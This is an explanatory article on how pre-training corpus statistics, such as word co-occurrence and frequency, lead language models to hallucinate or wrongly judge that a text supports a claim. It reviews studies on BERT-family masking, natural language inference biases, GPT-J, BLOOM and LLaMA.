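# How pre-training data leads language models to affirm unsupported claims

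## What hallucination and textual inference mean, and what pre-training rewards

A language model is a computer program that takes part of a text and estimates the probability of words that could fill the rest. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model learns to predict missing or next words in a very large body of text, called a corpus. Later stages turn the model into products such as ChatGPT, which answer questions and follow instructions.

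Some words, names and statements occur together in the pre-training corpus far more often than others. A model learns these patterns because they help it predict text, and they often lead it to the right answer. They can also lead it to state something false, or to report that a document supports a statement when the document does not. Hallucination is the general term for such errors.

### False claims and unsupported claims

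Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. This includes false claims, as well as claims that a text provided by the user does not support, even if they are true.

The second sense is the older one. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then adopted it. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained any span of words that the document did not support. As models became more capable, the term came to include claims that are wrong about the world, whether or not there is a source document.

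One of the news articles in the summarisation study shows how a true claim can still lack support. It reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and it does not mention the year of the election. A summary produced by a GPT model placed the election in 2016. That was correct, and the journalist's own summary gave the same year. But a reader who checks the year against the article will not find it there. (The same GPT summary also named a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, who does not exist.)

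To see how often this happens, Maynez and colleagues asked trained annotators to judge one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Between 73% and 79% of the summaries from four automatic systems contained unsupported material. So did 77% of the summaries written by journalists, which the researchers presumed to be factual. By contrast, over 90% of the material that the systems added from outside the articles was wrong. The systems date from 2020, so these percentages don't show how current models perform, but the distinction between unsupported and false material still holds.

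Whether a sentence counts as a hallucination therefore depends on what the evaluator takes as the reference. Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. The reply is wrong according to the passage but right about the real world. They propose that every evaluation specify its reference and a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. On a strict reading of their definition, a claim that the reference neither confirms nor rules out is "unknown" rather than a hallucination, so the year 2016 would not count as one if the article were the only reference. It does count under the broader usage, in which a hallucination is a claim that a model presents as fact and that is either false or unsupported by the text supplied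 to the model.

### Deciding what follows from a text

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one statement, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Most datasets use three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. The premise "The team defeated its rivals on Saturday" entails "The team played on Saturday", because the second statement must be true if the first is. It contradicts "The team did not play on Saturday". It is neutral towards "The team won the league", which could be true or false given the premise.

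A hypothesis labelled "neutral" may still be true, because the label describes only whether the premise supports it. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) pairs the premise "George Bush resided in Texas" with the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The hypothesis is true, but many people live in Texas without being politicians, so the premise does not entail it.

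Some early work built this point into the definition of entailment. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) describes a proposal under which a premise *p* entails a hypothesis *h* if and only if learning *p* makes *h* more probable (P(*h* | *p*) > P(*h*)). Any premise can barely raise the probability of a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France", and the researchers who made the proposal did not consider entailment relevant to world facts of this sort.

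Many entailments are directional, meaning they hold only one way. For example, "defeated" implies "played", but not the reverse. McKenna and colleagues consider directional entailments harder to infer and a deeper test of understanding than paraphrases, which hold both ways. One reason is that "defeated" and "played" appear in the same match reports, and their association is equally strong whichever comes first. A model that relies on this association alone cannot tell which word implies the other.

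Answering questions from a document calls for the same judgement. Suppose a user gives a model a company's annual report and asks whether the company made a profit. The answer "yes" is justified only if the report entails that the company made a profit. Every sentence of a summary has to meet the same standard, and some automatic checkers test for this directly. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) describes one such checker, FactCC, which labels each sentence of a summary as entailed or not entailed by the source.

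Some evidence suggests that the approach works. Maynez and colleagues ran an NLI classifier on their summaries and compared its scores with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness. The rank correlation was 0.431, against 0.197 for ROUGE-1, a common measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. When they used the classifier to pick one of four candidate summaries for each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. The improvement is moderate, and a correlation of 0.431 still leaves considerable disagreement between the classifier and the annotators.

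When a model answers "entails", its answer means that the premise supports the hypothesis. If the premise does not support it, the answer is a false positive and amounts to a small-scale hallucination, even when the hypothesis is true. Alansari and Luqman consider hallucination less frequent in NLI than in open-ended writing, because the model selects from a few fixed answers and has less room to fabricate. A fixed list prevents invented names and dates, but a model can still choose "entails" wrongly, and that error is easy to count in a short test with a known answer.

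### The prediction loss, with a worked example

Pre-training takes two main forms. In next-word prediction, the model predicts each word from the words before it. GPT models learn this way. In masked-word prediction, the training program hides words in a passage and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. Google's BERT is the usual example.

The procedure is much the same in either case. The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. The program then looks up the word that actually appeared, computes an error, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it, without checking whether the passage is true. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) call this method self-supervised training, because the corpus supplies the correct answers and nobody has to label anything.

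The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual word. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.1 costs 2.30 (using natural logarithms). Training aims to make the average as small as possible:

L = average of −log p(actual word | context)

The following example, in which the country, the cities and all the counts are invented, shows what this loss favours. Norland's largest city is Port Hale and its capital is Eston. The corpus contains 100 sentences that name Norland together with one of the two cities. Port Hale appears in 70 of them and Eston in 30. Now suppose that a model predicts the city from the country's name and ignores every other word in the sentence. It must give Port Hale the same probability, q, all 100 times, and its average loss is:

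L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

| Probability given to Port Hale | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.950 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 |

Setting the slope of L(q) to zero gives 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), so q = 0.7. The model's loss is therefore lowest when it reproduces the frequency in the corpus. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves this for any two outcomes. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) shows that for whole texts, the loss reaches its minimum only when the model's probability for each next word equals that word's conditional frequency in the data.

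To reduce the loss further, the model has to use more of the sentence. Suppose 20 of the 100 sentences contain the word "capital", and all 20 name Eston. A model that uses the word can give Eston a probability of 1 in those sentences. In the other 80, Port Hale appears 70 times, so the best probability for it is 0.875. The average loss falls from 0.611 to 0.301. But the gain depends on how often the helpful word appears. If only two of the 100 sentences contained "capital", the loss would fall only to 0.586, and training would push the model much less strongly towards using the word.

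A user now asks for the capital of Norland. The model that relies only on the country's name gives Port Hale a probability of 0.7 and answers wrongly. The link between Norland and Port Hale is a spurious correlation, a real regularity in the training data that helps prediction there but does not settle what is true or what follows. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) similarly describes hallucination as a model's reliance on high-frequency shortcuts from the corpus when the prompt calls for a different inference.

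Real models follow corpus frequencies closely, and in roughly the order the example suggests. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined about 1,400 pre-training snapshots of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Early on, the models' probabilities most closely matched how often each word appears overall. Later they came closer to how often a word follows the one before it, and then to how often it follows longer runs of words. Together with a measure of how similar a word is to its context, these frequencies explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' word probabilities. Larger models moved further from the shortest patterns. The study covers ordinary words in ordinary sentences, so it does not measure how often a model gets a capital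 city wrong. The results suggest that models learn cruder regularities first and that better ones partly displace them.

In the Norland example, the model that *does* use the word "capital" gets the lowest loss. The shortcut persists under this objective only in a model that has failed to learn something better, which limits how much of the error can be attributed to the loss itself. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe an extreme case, which they class as an error from a poor model. A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it. After both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", those two words are "out of", so the model cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" more than half the time.

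Kalai and colleagues also identify errors that no improvement in the model would remove. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong immediately after pre-training, even if every statement in the corpus is correct. But in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason why pre-training should cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once. The capitals of real countries appear many times, so errors about them need another explanation, which may be a spurious correlation.

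### Classifiers that never saw the premise

Before large language models came into general use, researchers had found that NLI systems exploited regularities of a different origin. Poliak and colleagues trained a classifier to label premise–hypothesis pairs while showing it only the hypothesis. It should have done no better than always picking the most common label. On SNLI, a dataset of some 550,000 pairs, it reached 69.0% accuracy, compared with 34.3% for the most common label. On MultiNLI, which draws on more varied sources, it reached 55.5%, compared with 35.5%. It did significantly better than the most common label on six of the ten datasets they tried.

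The way people wrote SNLI explains this. Its developers showed paid workers a photo caption and asked for one hypothesis per label. Workers who needed a contradiction often simply wrote that the person in the photo was asleep or that nobody was there. The researchers counted 52 uses of "Nobody", all in contradictions, and 108 uses of "sleeping", 88% of them in contradictions. A classifier that learns those words can label many pairs without any inference.

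Careless writing explains only part of the classifier's success. One dataset contains hypotheses about whether something was sentient, and the classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient" without seeing the premise. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of bias because the pattern reflects facts about the world rather than a quirk of the dataset. The hypothesis-only test is still used, for example in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), which applies it with ELECTRA, a pre-trained model.

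A classifier that links "Nobody" with contradiction has learned the link from the labelled pairs in a particular dataset, and a more carefully written dataset would not teach it. Better labels do not prevent a fault acquired in pre-training, because the fault is present before the model is trained on any labelled pairs. Because of this difference, McKenna and colleagues tested existing models without training them further. They asked the models whether each hypothesis was true and, separately, whether the premise entailed it. They report two biases, which they attribute to pre-training. Attestation bias makes a model more likely to answer "entails" when it already judges the hypothesis true. Relative frequency bias makes it more likely to answer "entails" when the hypothesis has more common wording than the premise.

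The two origins can mix. The 2018 classifier represented words as numerical vectors that earlier researchers had derived from 840 billion words and word fragments of web text, so it too started with information learned from a corpus. McKenna and colleagues speculate that an effect like attestation bias may have contributed to its scores, but they did not test this.

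## Predicting facts from nearby and co-occurring words

In the Norland example, a model could predict the city from the country's name alone, or from the name and the word "capital". A real sentence contains many more clues, and a correct prediction doesn't show which ones the model used. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where Lindgren was born, or it may only associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden.

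Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, tried to separate such clues by hiding words from a model and measuring how much its predictions worsened. They tested BERT and three successors, RoBERTa, SpanBERT and ALBERT. All four are masked-word models published between 2018 and 2020, whereas today's chatbots use next-word models. The results are still relevant to pre-training because the models had not been trained further to answer questions or follow instructions.

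### Three groups of clues

Li and colleagues took 4.8 million sentences from Wikipedia, which most masked models had already seen in pre-training. They matched each sentence with a fact in Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a predicate and an object. They then hid the words for the object in the sentence, and the model had to predict them.

The researchers' running example is a sentence that begins "Columbus born between 25 August and 31 October 1451, died 20 May 1506" and ends "was an Italian explorer". The subject is Columbus, the predicate is his date of death, and the missing words are "20 May 1506". The researchers then picked out three groups of words from the rest of the sentence.

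| Group | Rule for choosing the words | Words in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-dependent | They express the subject and predicate of the fact | Columbus, died |
| Positionally close | They stand nearest to the missing words | died, was |
| Highly co-occurring | They have the strongest statistical association with the missing words | Columbus, explorer |

For the knowledge-dependent group, the subject and predicate must also allow only one object in the database. Columbus died on one date, so his name and the word "died" determine the date. A sentence that names a film director and hides the title of one of his films would not qualify, because he may have made several. This definition comes from the paper's appendix. The main text mistakenly describes the group as the words for the predicate and *object*, which would include the answer itself.

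For the highly co-occurring group, the researchers used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word *w* appears in sentences that contain the missing words *o* with how often it appears in sentences generally:

PMI(w; o) = P(w | o) / P(w)

Suppose, using invented figures, that "explorer" appears in one in 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, but in one in 20 of those that contain "20 May 1506". Its PMI with the date is 0.05/0.0001, or 500. If "was" appears in 40% of all sentences and 50% of those with the date, its PMI is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. "Explorer" therefore ranks far above "was", even though "was" appears with the date ten times as often.

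The standard formula takes the logarithm of this ratio, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Ranking word pairs by PMI can give very different results from ranking them by count. In the corpus of Wikipedia and books used in *PMI-Masking* (Levine, Lenz and colleagues, 2020), "book is" appeared 34,772 times and "boolean algebra" only 849 times, but "boolean algebra" ranked around 16,000th by PMI and "book is" around 760,000th. By this measure, a highly co-occurring word is one that appears with the answer more often than its overall frequency would predict.

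Within each sentence, all the groups had the same number of words, about four on average. Li and colleagues also chose a group at random to estimate how much damage any masking would do.

### Measuring dependence

The test runs the model twice on each sentence. In the first run, only the answer is missing. The model ranks the words in its vocabulary by probability, and the researchers record the reciprocal rank of the correct word: 1 for first place, 0.5 for second, 0.1 for tenth, and zero for anything below 100th. In the second run, they also mask one of the groups and record the reciprocal rank again. The model's dependence on that group is the average fall across all sentences:

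dependence = average of (reciprocal rank with the group visible − reciprocal rank with the group masked)

In Li and colleagues' illustration, the model correctly predicts "20 May 1506" when given the rest of the sentence. When they mask "Columbus" and "died", it predicts "20 April 1506". If "May" dropped from first place to second, its reciprocal rank fell from 1 to 0.5, so the dependence for this word is 0.5. A drop from first to tenth would give 0.9, and a drop from tenth to 100th only 0.09. The measure therefore mainly reflects whether the correct word loses a place near the top.

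The results below are for BERT-base-cased, the smaller standard version of BERT. Accuracy is the percentage of sentences in which the model's first choice was correct.

| Words masked besides the answer | Dependence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.2% |
| Positionally close | 0.41 | 2.7% |
| Highly co-occurring | 0.18 | 19.7% |
| Knowledge-dependent | 0.16 | 22.1% |
| Random | 0.11 | 26.7% |

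The model almost never recovered the fact when the words next to the gap were masked, but it still succeeded more than half as often as before when the masked words were those that logically determine the answer (knowledge-dependent words). Masking random words lowered its success rate by 9.5 percentage points. Masking adjacent words lowered it by a further 24.0 points, co-occurring words by a further 7.0, and knowledge-dependent words by a further 4.7.

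Li and colleagues tested 17 versions of the four models, and all of them depended less on the knowledge-dependent words than on either of the other two kinds. Using a larger model or more training data did not change this. They concluded that the models work quite differently from a database, which retrieves an object from its subject and predicate.

### Reworded questions

A model can complete a familiar sentence correctly and still fail when a user asks about the same fact in other words. *Pre-training Language Models with Deterministic Factual Knowledge* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same team, gives an example. A masked model correctly completed "War Horse is an American war film directed by" with Steven Spielberg, but it completed "The director of the American war film War Horse is" with Keanu Reeves.

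The second step of the 2022 experiment examined whether dependence on a particular group of words goes with this kind of failure. Li and colleagues filled templates with facts from the database to produce 7.6 million questions, with several wordings for each fact. They scored the model on two measures:

- Accuracy is the average reciprocal rank of the correct answer across the different wordings.
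- Consistency is the proportion of pairs of wordings that receive the same first answer.

They multiplied accuracy by consistency to get one score per fact, so a model with an accuracy of 0.8 and a consistency of 0.5 would score 0.4. They then correlated this score with the model's dependence on each group when it predicted the same fact in the original Wikipedia sentence, including only sentences that the model had completed correctly.

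BERT-base-cased did somewhat better on reworded questions about facts for which it had relied on knowledge-dependent words, meaning the subject and predicate (correlation 0.15), and somewhat worse where it had relied on close words (−0.22). The correlation for co-occurring words was almost exactly zero. Across all 17 models, the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.30 for knowledge-dependent words and from −0.22 to −0.04 for close words. These relationships are weak, as even the strongest accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the scores.

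One Wikipedia sentence places the community of Kimwenza in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in the south of "the capital, Kinshasa". When the researchers masked the knowledge-dependent words, the reciprocal rank of "Kinshasa" in SpanBERT-large's predictions fell by 0.86. Masking the close words or the co-occurring words made no difference. The model also answered all three reworded questions correctly, including "Congo's capital is".

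The other sentence describes Drayton, a hamlet near the English town of Daventry. Here, masking the knowledge-dependent words had no effect, while masking the close words lowered the reciprocal rank by 0.95 and masking the co-occurring words lowered it by 0.85. The model scored zero on all three reworded questions, such as "Drayton is located in". (The paper's discussion gives the missing word as "England", but the questions ask for Daventry.)

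The Drayton case is weaker evidence than it looks. England has several places called Drayton, so a question that gives only the name has no single answer. The sentence also mentions Daventry twice. If the researchers hid only one mention, the model could have copied the other without knowing anything about Drayton. The Congo's capital is also far better known than a hamlet's location, which alone could explain why the model answered one set of questions and failed the other.

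The correlations have the same problem. Facts that appear often and in many wordings may be easier to recall from the subject and predicate, and also easier to recall when a question is reworded. Dependence on knowledge-dependent words would then correlate with good performance without causing it.

Li and colleagues' follow-up comes closer to a causal test because it changed the training. They continued pre-training RoBERTa and another model, BART, on Wikipedia passages, and hid an object only when the visible subject and predicate allowed a single answer. They also added a task that rewarded the model for giving the correct answer a higher probability when those clues were visible than when they were masked. They report that the resulting models answered factual questions more accurately and consistently. This fits their earlier conclusion, although the full method changed both the choice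 of hidden words and the training tasks.

### Objections to the masking test

Masking the words nearest the answer also removes information about grammar and position. In the Columbus sentence, "died" and "was" show that the gap needs a phrase such as a date, a place or a cause of death. Even a system that had stored the date of Columbus's death would need this information. With about four neighbouring words masked and an answer of about two words, the model typically has to work out which blanks in a run of six should hold the answer. Some of the fall from 36.2% to 2.7% must come from this loss. The experiment cannot show how much, because the randomly masked words were usually scattered through the sentence and did not create the same long gap.

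The masks themselves may also confuse a model. On average, the test hid about a quarter of the words in a sentence, whereas BERT's pre-training selected 15% of the tokens (words or parts of words) for prediction. For ALBERT-base-v2, a version of the more compact BERT variant ALBERT, the test mostly measures how badly the model copes with missing text. Masking the knowledge-dependent words cut its accuracy from 32.8% to 3.6%, and masking random words had exactly the same effect. Its dependence score was slightly higher for random words (0.402) than for knowledge-dependent ones (0.399).

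A low score for knowledge-dependent words is also hard to interpret when the sentence contains other clues to the same fact. After the researchers masked "Columbus" and "died", the sentence still described an Italian explorer born in 1451, which is enough for a person who knows the history to identify him. In the illustration, the model still gave the right day and year. It may have recognised Columbus from the remaining words or memorised the sentence, but neither would mean that it ignored the name when the name was present.

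The groups also share many words. Of the words in the knowledge-dependent and highly co-occurring groups, 44% belonged to both. The overlap was 21% between knowledge-dependent and close words, and 19% between close and co-occurring words. In the Columbus sentence, masking either the knowledge-dependent or the co-occurring group removes "Columbus", so the two differ only in whether they also remove "died" or "explorer". Li and colleagues argue that overlap does not impair their estimates, because the groups are quite different across the whole set of sentences. The knowledge-dependent and co-occurring groups were identical in only 3% of sentences. But a shared word contributes to both scores, and a separate test of words that belonged to only one group would have been more informative.

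In BERT-base-cased, dependence on co-occurring words exceeded dependence on knowledge-dependent words by only 0.02, and the two accuracies differed by 2.4 points. In SpanBERT-large, the differences were 0.10 and 10.1 points. The claim that masked models favour co-occurrence over knowledge therefore has reasonable support for some models but little for the original BERT. Close words had a larger effect consistently across models, but part of that effect comes from the loss of grammatical information.

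Li and colleagues also found that dependence on close words rose with accuracy on the original Wikipedia sentences. They interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the model has learned the training sentences without learning facts it can use elsewhere. However, some of this relationship follows from defining dependence as a fall in the correct word's reciprocal rank, which can be large only if the model ranked that word highly to begin with.

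### Other evidence from masked models

In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) examined co-occurrence without masking any clues. They counted how often subjects and objects appeared in the same sentence in Wikipedia and a collection of books, which were used to train the 32 masked language models they studied. For each subject, they compared the object that appeared with it most often to the second most frequent one. They included some prompts for which the most frequent object would probably be wrong. One model completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

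After adjusting for how often each pair appeared, Elazar and colleagues estimated that being the subject's most frequent partner raised an object's chance of being BERT-base's answer by 18.5 percentage points, and BERT-large's by 19.8. The effect of the exact sentence appearing in the training data was much smaller, at 3.0 and 4.1 points respectively. These results support the view that masked models use co-occurrence, and they avoid the problem of unnatural inputs. However, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, nobody retrained the models on altered text, so the estimates are reliable only if the researchers accounted for every relevant factor. The most frequent partner is also often the correct answer, as France is for Paris, so some of the effect may come from facts the model has learned.

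Levine and colleagues retrained models, and their results help explain why pre-training encourages reliance on neighbouring words. BERT's training hides individual tokens at random, so the surrounding tokens usually stay visible. If one piece of "eigenvalue" is hidden, the model can restore it from the other pieces without using the rest of the sentence.

To test this, the researchers shrank the model's vocabulary from 30,000 tokens to 2,000, which split far more words into pieces. On SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the score of a model trained with random masking fell from 79.3 to 72.8. With whole-word masking, the score fell only from 79.7 to 77.6. Part of the decline may have occurred because words took up more tokens and the model could therefore read less text at once, but this affected both methods. Levine and colleagues then masked word groups with high PMI together, and their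 model matched earlier methods after about half the training.

The figures from Li and colleagues suggest a similar benefit for facts. When they masked the close words, BERT-large-cased lost 93% of its accuracy (from 36.9% to 2.7%). A version trained with whole-word masking lost 77%, and SpanBERT-large, which learned to fill longer gaps, lost 68%. Close words were still the most important group in all three models, so the change in masking reduced their reliance on those words but didn't remove it. The smaller losses may also simply mean that models trained on longer gaps are better at handling a long run of blanks.

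### Models that predict the next word

The masking test cannot be applied directly to next-word models, which use only the words before the gap. In the Columbus sentence, such a model could use "died" but not "was" or "explorer", which come after the gap. No one appears to have published a direct replication on such models. Much of the later research is about where networks store facts, which is a separate question from which words in a sentence prompt the recall. For example, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models and finds differences between them.

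Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) provide closer evidence in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small next-word models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving details such as birth date, university and employer. In the basic version, the corpus contained one biography per person, with the sentences always in the same order. After pre-training, they trained the models further on questions about half of the people, then tested them with questions about the other half.

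The models could reproduce the biographies but did poorly on questions about people in the second half, whatever the model's size or the length of training. Accuracy was close to zero in some cases, but it rose significantly when the pre-training text included several wordings of each biography or presented its sentences in shuffled order. The researchers then examined the models' internal representations and found that models trained on varied text had tied each fact almost entirely to the person's name, while those trained without it had spread the fact over many words of the biography.

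Allen-Zhu and Li controlled the text and changed one feature at a time, so their results are stronger evidence about pre-training than the correlations from masked models. When a fact always appears in the same wording, a model can learn to recall it from the surrounding words, and then fail to recall it when a question leaves those words out. But the biographies were artificial and the models had at most 682 million parameters. Well-known people are described on the web in many wordings, so the problem should be worst for facts that the corpus states only once or twice.

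In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) took larger pre-trained models, including LLaMA 3 and Gemma, and trained them further on invented facts, such as that Andoria's capital is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. One set of texts stated each fact directly in ten different wordings. The other set conveyed the facts indirectly. For example, a passage might give three cities a colour each and then state the colour of the country's capital, so that the correct city appeared with the country no more often than the other two did.

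LLaMA 3 8B answered simple questions with 100% accuracy after training on either kind of text. But when a question required combining two facts, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for, accuracy was 38.8% after the direct statements and 92.5% after the indirect ones. After training on the direct statements, the model had learned which names belong together, but it gave the correct city nearly the same probability after "the capital city is" as after "the capital city is *not*".

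Ten wordings did not prevent this, which seems to conflict with the benefit that Allen-Zhu and Li found from varied text. But the tests differ. Allen-Zhu and Li asked for single facts about people whose biographies were in the model's training data, and Zhang and colleagues' models also answered single-fact questions without difficulty. Zhang and colleagues studied 20 pairs of facts added after pre-training, so their results show that next-word prediction *can* teach co-occurrence in place of a relation, but not how often that happened with the facts these models learned from their original corpus.

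## When frequent word pairs produce wrong answers

Some developers publish a model's training corpus, so researchers can count how often two names appear together in it and compare the counts with the model's errors. Kang and Choi (2023) did this in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* for three sizes of GPT-Neo and the larger GPT-J, which are next-word models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. All four learned from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of text from 22 sources.

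### How often the more frequent name wins

Kang and Choi used facts covering 41 relations, such as a person's birthplace or a company's owner. They turned each fact into an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital of Canada is", and recorded whether the model ranked the correct object first. They then counted the documents in the Pile that contained both the subject and a possible object. This count ignores distance, so two names at opposite ends of a long document count as much as two in the same sentence.

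All four models did worse when the correct object appeared in a smaller share of the documents that mentioned the subject. The examples below are errors by GPT-J, which could choose only among objects of the right type, such as places for a birthplace. The numbers are counts of documents that mention both the subject and each answer.

| Unfinished sentence | Correct answer | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
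| La Promesse was created in | Belgium (87) | France (3,420) |
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |

In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the correct answer did. The figure was 15% when the correct answer appeared in at least half (but not all) of the documents mentioning the subject, and 95% when it appeared in fewer than one in 64.

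This pattern is partly arithmetic, because if the correct answer appears in almost none of the subject's documents, nearly any familiar wrong answer will have a higher count. Kang and Choi do not report how often a randomly chosen wrong answer would have had a higher count than the correct one, so it is unclear how much of the 95% to discount. They do report that in this group the model's wrong answers appeared in 26% of the subject's documents on average, compared with 1% for the correct answers. This suggests that GPT-J's wrong answers came from an association with the subject, although words such as "London" appear in many documents whatever the subject.

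In the other 62% of errors, the wrong answer had no advantage in the counts. Across all errors, the correct answer appeared in more of the subject's documents (46% on average) than the wrong one did (35%). A more frequent rival therefore cannot explain most of GPT-J's mistakes. (The paper's opening example, in which a model names Toronto as the capital of Canada, is hypothetical, though later work cites it as a real error.)

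Larger models recalled more facts, but their accuracy still fell as the pairs became rarer. Kang and Choi saw the same trend in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has not published those models' training data, so the researchers used counts from the Pile instead.

They also tried fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning on about 20,000 facts substantially raised accuracy on other facts, perhaps because the models learned what kind of word each sentence needed. Accuracy remained lower for rare pairs. This was true even of the facts in the fine-tuning set, although all but the smallest model memorised most of them.

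As a remedy, Kang and Choi removed up to half of the fine-tuning facts, starting with those whose subject and object were most strongly linked in the Pile. Compared with removing facts at random, this helped GPT-J learn the rare facts that remained but made it worse at frequent ones. It made almost no difference to facts outside the fine-tuning set, which is unsurprising because learning where Yutaka Abe died doesn't help a model predict where Tim Mitchell was born.

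### Too little evidence, or too strong a rival

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested how a model's accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

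The counts are a rough measure of the evidence. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant. They also checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, the opposite of the models' pattern.

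To test for a causal link, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. Before the second run, they chose questions with differing numbers of matching documents and deleted all of those documents, about 30% of the corpus. The retrained model did much worse on questions that had originally had many matching documents. It also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall, but the large drop in performance on those questions is good evidence that models need the matching documents to answer them.

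These results point to two ways in which a model can get a fact wrong. The corpus may contain too little evidence for the correct answer, so the model never learns it. Or it may contain enough evidence for the correct answer but associate the subject more strongly with something else. Bell Labs and Nokia share 1,744 documents, so GPT-J had many chances to learn the connection, yet it answered "Google". (The count doesn't show how many of those documents mention who owns Bell Labs.)

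Adding documents about a little-known film director should help a model that has read almost nothing about her. But if a model already associates Bell Labs with Google, more documents about Bell Labs will help only if they strengthen the link with Nokia relative to Google, or teach the model to take the words "is owned by" into account.

Neither study fully separates the two failures, because when a correct answer rarely appears with its subject, wrong answers usually appear with that subject more often. The retraining experiment has the same limitation. Deleting every document that mentions both Dante and Florence removes the evidence for Florence, but it also leaves Dante more strongly associated with other cities than with Florence.

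Increasing model size reduces both failures only up to a point. Extrapolating from BLOOM models, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts competitively. That is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest model they tested, so the estimate is rough, and it is weak evidence about models trained in other ways. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023) also found that larger models were mainly better at recalling popular facts and improved little on obscure ones.

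### Learning the association without the fact

A model can give the right answer without having learned how the two names are related. This happened in Zhang and colleagues' experiment on invented countries when models learned from direct statements of the facts rather than from indirect passages.

The researchers used two ratios to separate an association from knowledge of the fact:

- The comparison ratio divides the probability of the correct city after "The capital city of Andoria is" by the probability of another city in the same place.
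- The negation ratio divides the probability of the correct city after "is" by its probability after "is not".

In an invented example, a model gives Copperton a probability of 0.90 after "is" and 0.88 after "is not", while another city gets 0.01 after "is". The comparison ratio is 90, so the model has learned to associate Copperton with Andoria. The negation ratio is only 1.02, so the model barely distinguishes affirming from denying that Copperton is the capital. Training on direct statements produced the same pattern, but after training on the indirect passages, both ratios were well above 1.

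Models often handle "not" badly, so a low negation ratio alone would be weak evidence. But results on questions that use the facts in other ways support the same conclusion. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA 3 8B.

| Question | After direct statements | After indirect passages |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four animals is Copperton famous for? | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
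| Which runs faster, Copperton's famous animal or Northbridge's? | 65.0% | 84.0% |

A larger model, LLaMA 3 70B, did no better after training on the direct statements. It scored 42.5% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 100% after training on the indirect passages. However, the researchers trained it with a method that adjusts far fewer parameters, so its results do not isolate the effect of model size.

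Zhang and colleagues then looked for which parts of the network each kind of learning had changed. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and fine-tuning changes the parameters in all of them. The researchers restored the layers to their values from before fine-tuning, one after another, starting from either end of the stack, and noted when accuracy fell.

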